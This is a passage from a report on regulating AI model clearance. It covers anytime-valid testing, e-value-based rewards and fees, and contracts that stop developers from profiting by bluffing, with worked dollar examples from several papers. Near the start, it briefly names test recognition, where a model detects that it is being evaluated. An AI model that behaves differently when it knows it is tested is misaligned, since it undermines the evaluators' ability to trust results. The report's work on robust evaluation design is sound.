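A regulator that adopts an anytime-valid test doesn't have to approve the number of tasks, decide when the developer may look at the data, forbid extensions or ask what the developer would have done after a different result.

The regulator must still control what goes into the test. It must ensure that the model, the betting rule and the scoring are fixed before the tasks exist, keep a log of official runs, set a standard for elicitation, and ensure that the grading is independent. Test recognition, where the model detects that it is being tested, is the hardest to control because the only control described here that removes it works after release.

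Giving an outside assessor the model's files, the tasks and the log would cover most of what the regulator must control. But an assessor with that much control could also come close to running an ordinary test properly. Anytime validity would still let the assessor clear a safe model sooner, and add tasks if the first batch was inconclusive. When the developer runs the test itself, anytime validity removes more of the regulator's work, but the regulator has less reason to trust the results that go into the e-value.

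## Tying approval or payment to e-values

A regulator can also influence which models developers submit for testing. If clearance is worth hundreds of millions of dollars and a test costs two million, a developer that knows its model is above the threshold may apply anyway, hoping for a lucky result. The regulator can use e-values to work out when that gamble is profitable.

### Rewards that don't pay a bluffer

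Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study a deal in which a developer pays C for a test and receives a reward L that depends on the results and is never negative. A developer is bluffing if it applies although it knows the null hypothesis is true. They show that bluffing developers can't expect a profit exactly when L/C is an e-value. The proof takes two lines. The developer's expected profit is

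(expected value of L) − C = C × (expected value of L/C − 1).

This is at most zero for every model at or above the threshold exactly when the expected value of L/C is at most 1 for every such model, meaning that L/C is an e-value.

Suppose the test in the running example has 50 tasks and costs $2 million, and the reward is $2 million times the final e-value. The developer receives $28 million with 4 successes and about $220,000 with 10. The table shows what the developer can expect before the test starts.

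| True success rate | Expected reward | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $41 million | $39 million |
| 15% | $9.3 million | $7.3 million |
| 20% | $2 million | 0 |
| 30% | $0.08 million | −$1.9 million |

The regulator doesn't have to pay this money itself. In Bates and colleagues' version, L is a license to earn up to that amount from selling the product. The developer may choose its own bet, as long as the result is an e-value. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of good and bad applicants gets the best worst-case outcome if and only if it uses a contract of this kind. Under any other contract, if nearly all potential applicants are bluffers, they apply in large numbers and some get through by chance.

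### Stopping early when the fee is already paid

The argument still holds under optional stopping if the reward is C times an e-process and the developer pays C before the first task. A stopped e-process is an e-value, so the two-line proof applies to whatever stopping rule the developer picks. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) also prove the converse in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*. If the reward is a single payment at the end, any contract that keeps bluffers from profiting, whatever the stopping rule, must have this form.

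This changes if stopping early saves money. Suppose the $2 million is the price of 50 tasks at $40,000 each, and the developer pays for each task as it runs. A developer with a model at exactly 20% can spend $40,000 on one task, stop, and collect an expected $2 million.

One remedy is a nonrefundable fee. Any additional running costs make bluffing even less attractive, though they may also deter developers of safe models. Bates and colleagues offer another remedy, in which the developer bets only money it has already spent. Each payment is added to the license's value, and the next result multiplies the total. After one failure, the license is worth $40,000 × 1.125 = $45,000. After a second, it is worth ($45,000 + $40,000) × 1.125, or about $95,600. For a model at the threshold, the license's expected value always equals the developer's expected spending.

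Their version needs a maximum number of rounds because a developer with unlimited funds could otherwise cash in its license after every task and keep playing until it was ahead, which eventually happens even in a fair game.

Customers of AI companies face a similar problem, because a provider can quietly answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how ordinary performance pay fails when the customer can leave at any time. If the customer pays only for an unbroken run of successes but leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to run the better model. If the customer pays per success and leaves after the first one, the provider gets one payment whichever model it runs. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost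 3.4 times as much, so the cheaper model would have been more profitable. Among the contracts that work whatever rule the customer uses to decide when to leave, the one with the smallest maximum payment is proportional to a likelihood-ratio test of the kind used in this report.

### A fixed prize for approval

With clearance, the developer usually gets a fixed prize V instead, the value of being allowed to release the model, if the e-value ever reaches 1/α, and nothing otherwise. A developer bluffing with a model at the threshold has a chance of about α of reaching 1/α, so its expected gain is about αV − C.

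Suppose, for illustration, that C is $2 million and V is $500 million. At the 5% level, the bluffer expects a profit of $25 million − $2 million = $23 million. Removing that profit requires an α of at most 2/500, or 0.4%, which raises the required e-value from 20 to 250. At the running example's growth rate, the average number of tasks needed to clear a model with a 10% success rate then rises from about 82 to about 150. The test lengthens slowly as V grows, with each tenfold increase adding about 63 tasks. The regulator could instead keep the required e-value at 20 and charge $25 million.

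The stricter bar mostly affects models just above the threshold. At the original bar of 20, a model with a true rate of 25% has roughly a 0.4% chance of clearance, so its developer would about break even by bluffing. For models with a true rate of 30% or more, bluffing loses money even at the original bar.

The calculation also assumes that the developer spends the full $2 million whatever happens. If it instead pays $20,000 per task and can quit early, a bar of 250 is too low. A developer whose model is at the threshold could quit whenever the e-value fell below 0.1. It would then spend less than $1.4 million on average for at least a 0.32% chance of clearance, which is worth at least $1.6 million.

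Bates and colleagues do the same calculation for drug approval, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. The table shows the expected profit from submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules.

| Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625% (two successful trials) | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
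| 0.5% (one trial at a stricter level) | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| 4.94% (success in either of two trials) | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The third rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which discourage bluffing.

### Developers who aren't sure

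Few developers know their model's true success rate, and a bar that deters a developer who is sure its model is at the threshold may not deter one who is unsure. For example, a developer might think there is a 99% chance its model is at the threshold and a 1% chance it is safely below. With the bar at 250 and no limit on testing, a safe model is sure to pass eventually, so the developer expects $5 million (0.01 × $500 million) from that possibility and about $2 million from a false clearance. It still expects to gain about $5 million after paying the fee, so it applies. If many developers like this apply and their estimates are right, about 28% of the models cleared will be at the threshold.

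Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, bound this share. A developer that applies only when it expects a profit reveals something about its own beliefs by applying. If developers care only about expected profit and α is below C/V, the share of approvals that are false is at most

(αV/C) × (V − C)/((1 − α)V).

At α = 0.4%, where αV equals C, the bound is 100%, so it is useless. At α = 0.1%, the bound is about 25%, but reaching the required e-value of 1,000 takes about 188 tasks on average for a model at 10%.

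Raising the bar or the fee also discourages developers of products that might be very good. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a regulator that refunds part of the testing costs if the product is approved. The regulator approves the product when a running e-value reaches a fixed bar, and the developer can quit after any trial. In simulations based on antibiotic development, this scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials that don't proceed in stages. In the running example, refunding the full $2 million after clearance would barely weaken deterrence, because the prize would rise only from $500 million to $502 million and the highest safe α would stay at almost 0.4%.

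### Paying in stages

A regulator can also pay the prize in installments. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas describe contracts that pay an installment r when the e-value first reaches a level a, and never take it back. By Ville's inequality, a bluffer collects that installment with probability at most 1/a, so the bluffer receives at most r/a from it on average. A bluffer can't expect to profit as long as the values of r/a for all the installments add up to no more than C.

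For example, the regulator could permit a limited release worth $20 million at an e-value of 20, and a general release worth a further $480 million at an e-value of 480. Each stage uses $1 million of the $2 million fee. A model with a 10% success rate would typically reach limited release after about 82 tasks and general release after about 168, whereas a single approval for both would take about 150. The limited release must be worth no more than $20 million, which may be hard to ensure if it also brings in investors.

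### Getting developers to report honestly

A developer often knows more about its model than the regulator does, so the regulator might want to learn the developer's estimate of the success rate. If the regulator asks for that estimate, uses it as the planning rate for the bet, and sets a reward proportional to the resulting likelihood ratio, the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

When a model is below the threshold, the largest stake brings the highest expected payment, and a developer gets that stake by reporting 0%. A developer whose model is at 10% expects $41 million from the 50-task test if it reports 10%, and $722 million if it reports 0%. In the second case, the developer has a 0.5% chance of receiving $140 billion, which requires the model to fail every task, and otherwise receives nothing.

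*Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows the same failure for normally distributed data, where every developer with a positive effect gains by claiming a larger one. If developers also report how noisy their data are, they can profit even from a bluff by understating the noise.

He constructs contracts that avoid both problems. Every developer that meets the requirement can expect a profit but bluffers can't, and an honest report gives a higher expected reward than any other. The contracts are also admissible, meaning no other valid e-value pays at least as much for every result and more for some. For normal data, one version works even if the developer knows the average effect but not the variance.

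For scores between 0 and 1, an assessor can't get both honest reporting and admissible e-values from a single observation. With one observation, every admissible e-value is a bet of the form used in the running example, so all developers below the threshold prefer the largest stake. Two independent observations are enough to get both. Roughly, the first measures whether the model is on the safe side of the threshold, and the second scores the report. In a capability test, the assessor could group the tasks into pairs and multiply the resulting e-values.

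The incentive to be honest can still be weak. An honest developer whose model has a 10% success rate has an expected reward of about $33 million under Ramdas's contract for bounded scores, applied to 25 pairs of tasks at close to the largest stakes the contract allows. Claiming a success rate of zero lowers that reward by only about $120,000. This is far better than a contract that rewards the lie with hundreds of millions of dollars, but a developer with any other reason to exaggerate might ignore the loss.

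These results also assume that the number of observations is fixed before the developer reports. Ramdas leaves open what happens when a developer chooses its report and its stopping rule together, because the report that is best for every fixed length may not be best for a test the developer can stop. For now, a regulator that allows early stopping can't rely on these contracts for honest estimates, but the bound on false clearances doesn't depend on them.

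A related approach lets developers choose from a list of tests. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), each option combines an approval threshold, a fee and a prize, and the developer's choice reveals how confident it is that its product is effective.

### Where the incentives fail

The calculations above assume that a developer cares only about average profit. Most companies avoid risk to some degree, and Bates and colleagues show that bluffers who dislike risk stay out of these contracts too. Some developers of safe models may also stay out. A developer that likes risk is more worrying, such as a start-up that will close unless its model is cleared. It has little to lose by spending its last $2 million on a gamble that loses money on average, so a bar calculated from average profit may not deter it.

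Rewards proportional to an e-value are also hard to apply to model releases, because the regulator would have to cap the developer's profits. The FDA doesn't cap drug profits, and capping the profits from a general-purpose AI model looks harder still. A regulator that could cap profits at L wouldn't need to know what the market was worth. Bates and colleagues show that a developer that can earn at most R would choose an all-or-nothing test at level C/R on its own. With a yes-or-no clearance, the regulator has to estimate V, which the developer has an incentive to understate. A developer may also value a release for reasons other than revenue, such as getting ahead of a rival.

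Finally, a fee that makes bluffing unprofitable can still leave the risk of a false clearance too high. If the regulator charges $25 million and keeps the bar at 20, a developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe still has up to a 5% chance of clearance. If the model could help someone cause mass casualties, the fee would not repair the damage. The regulator should therefore set the error rate at C/V or the highest rate it can tolerate given the possible harm, whichever is lower.
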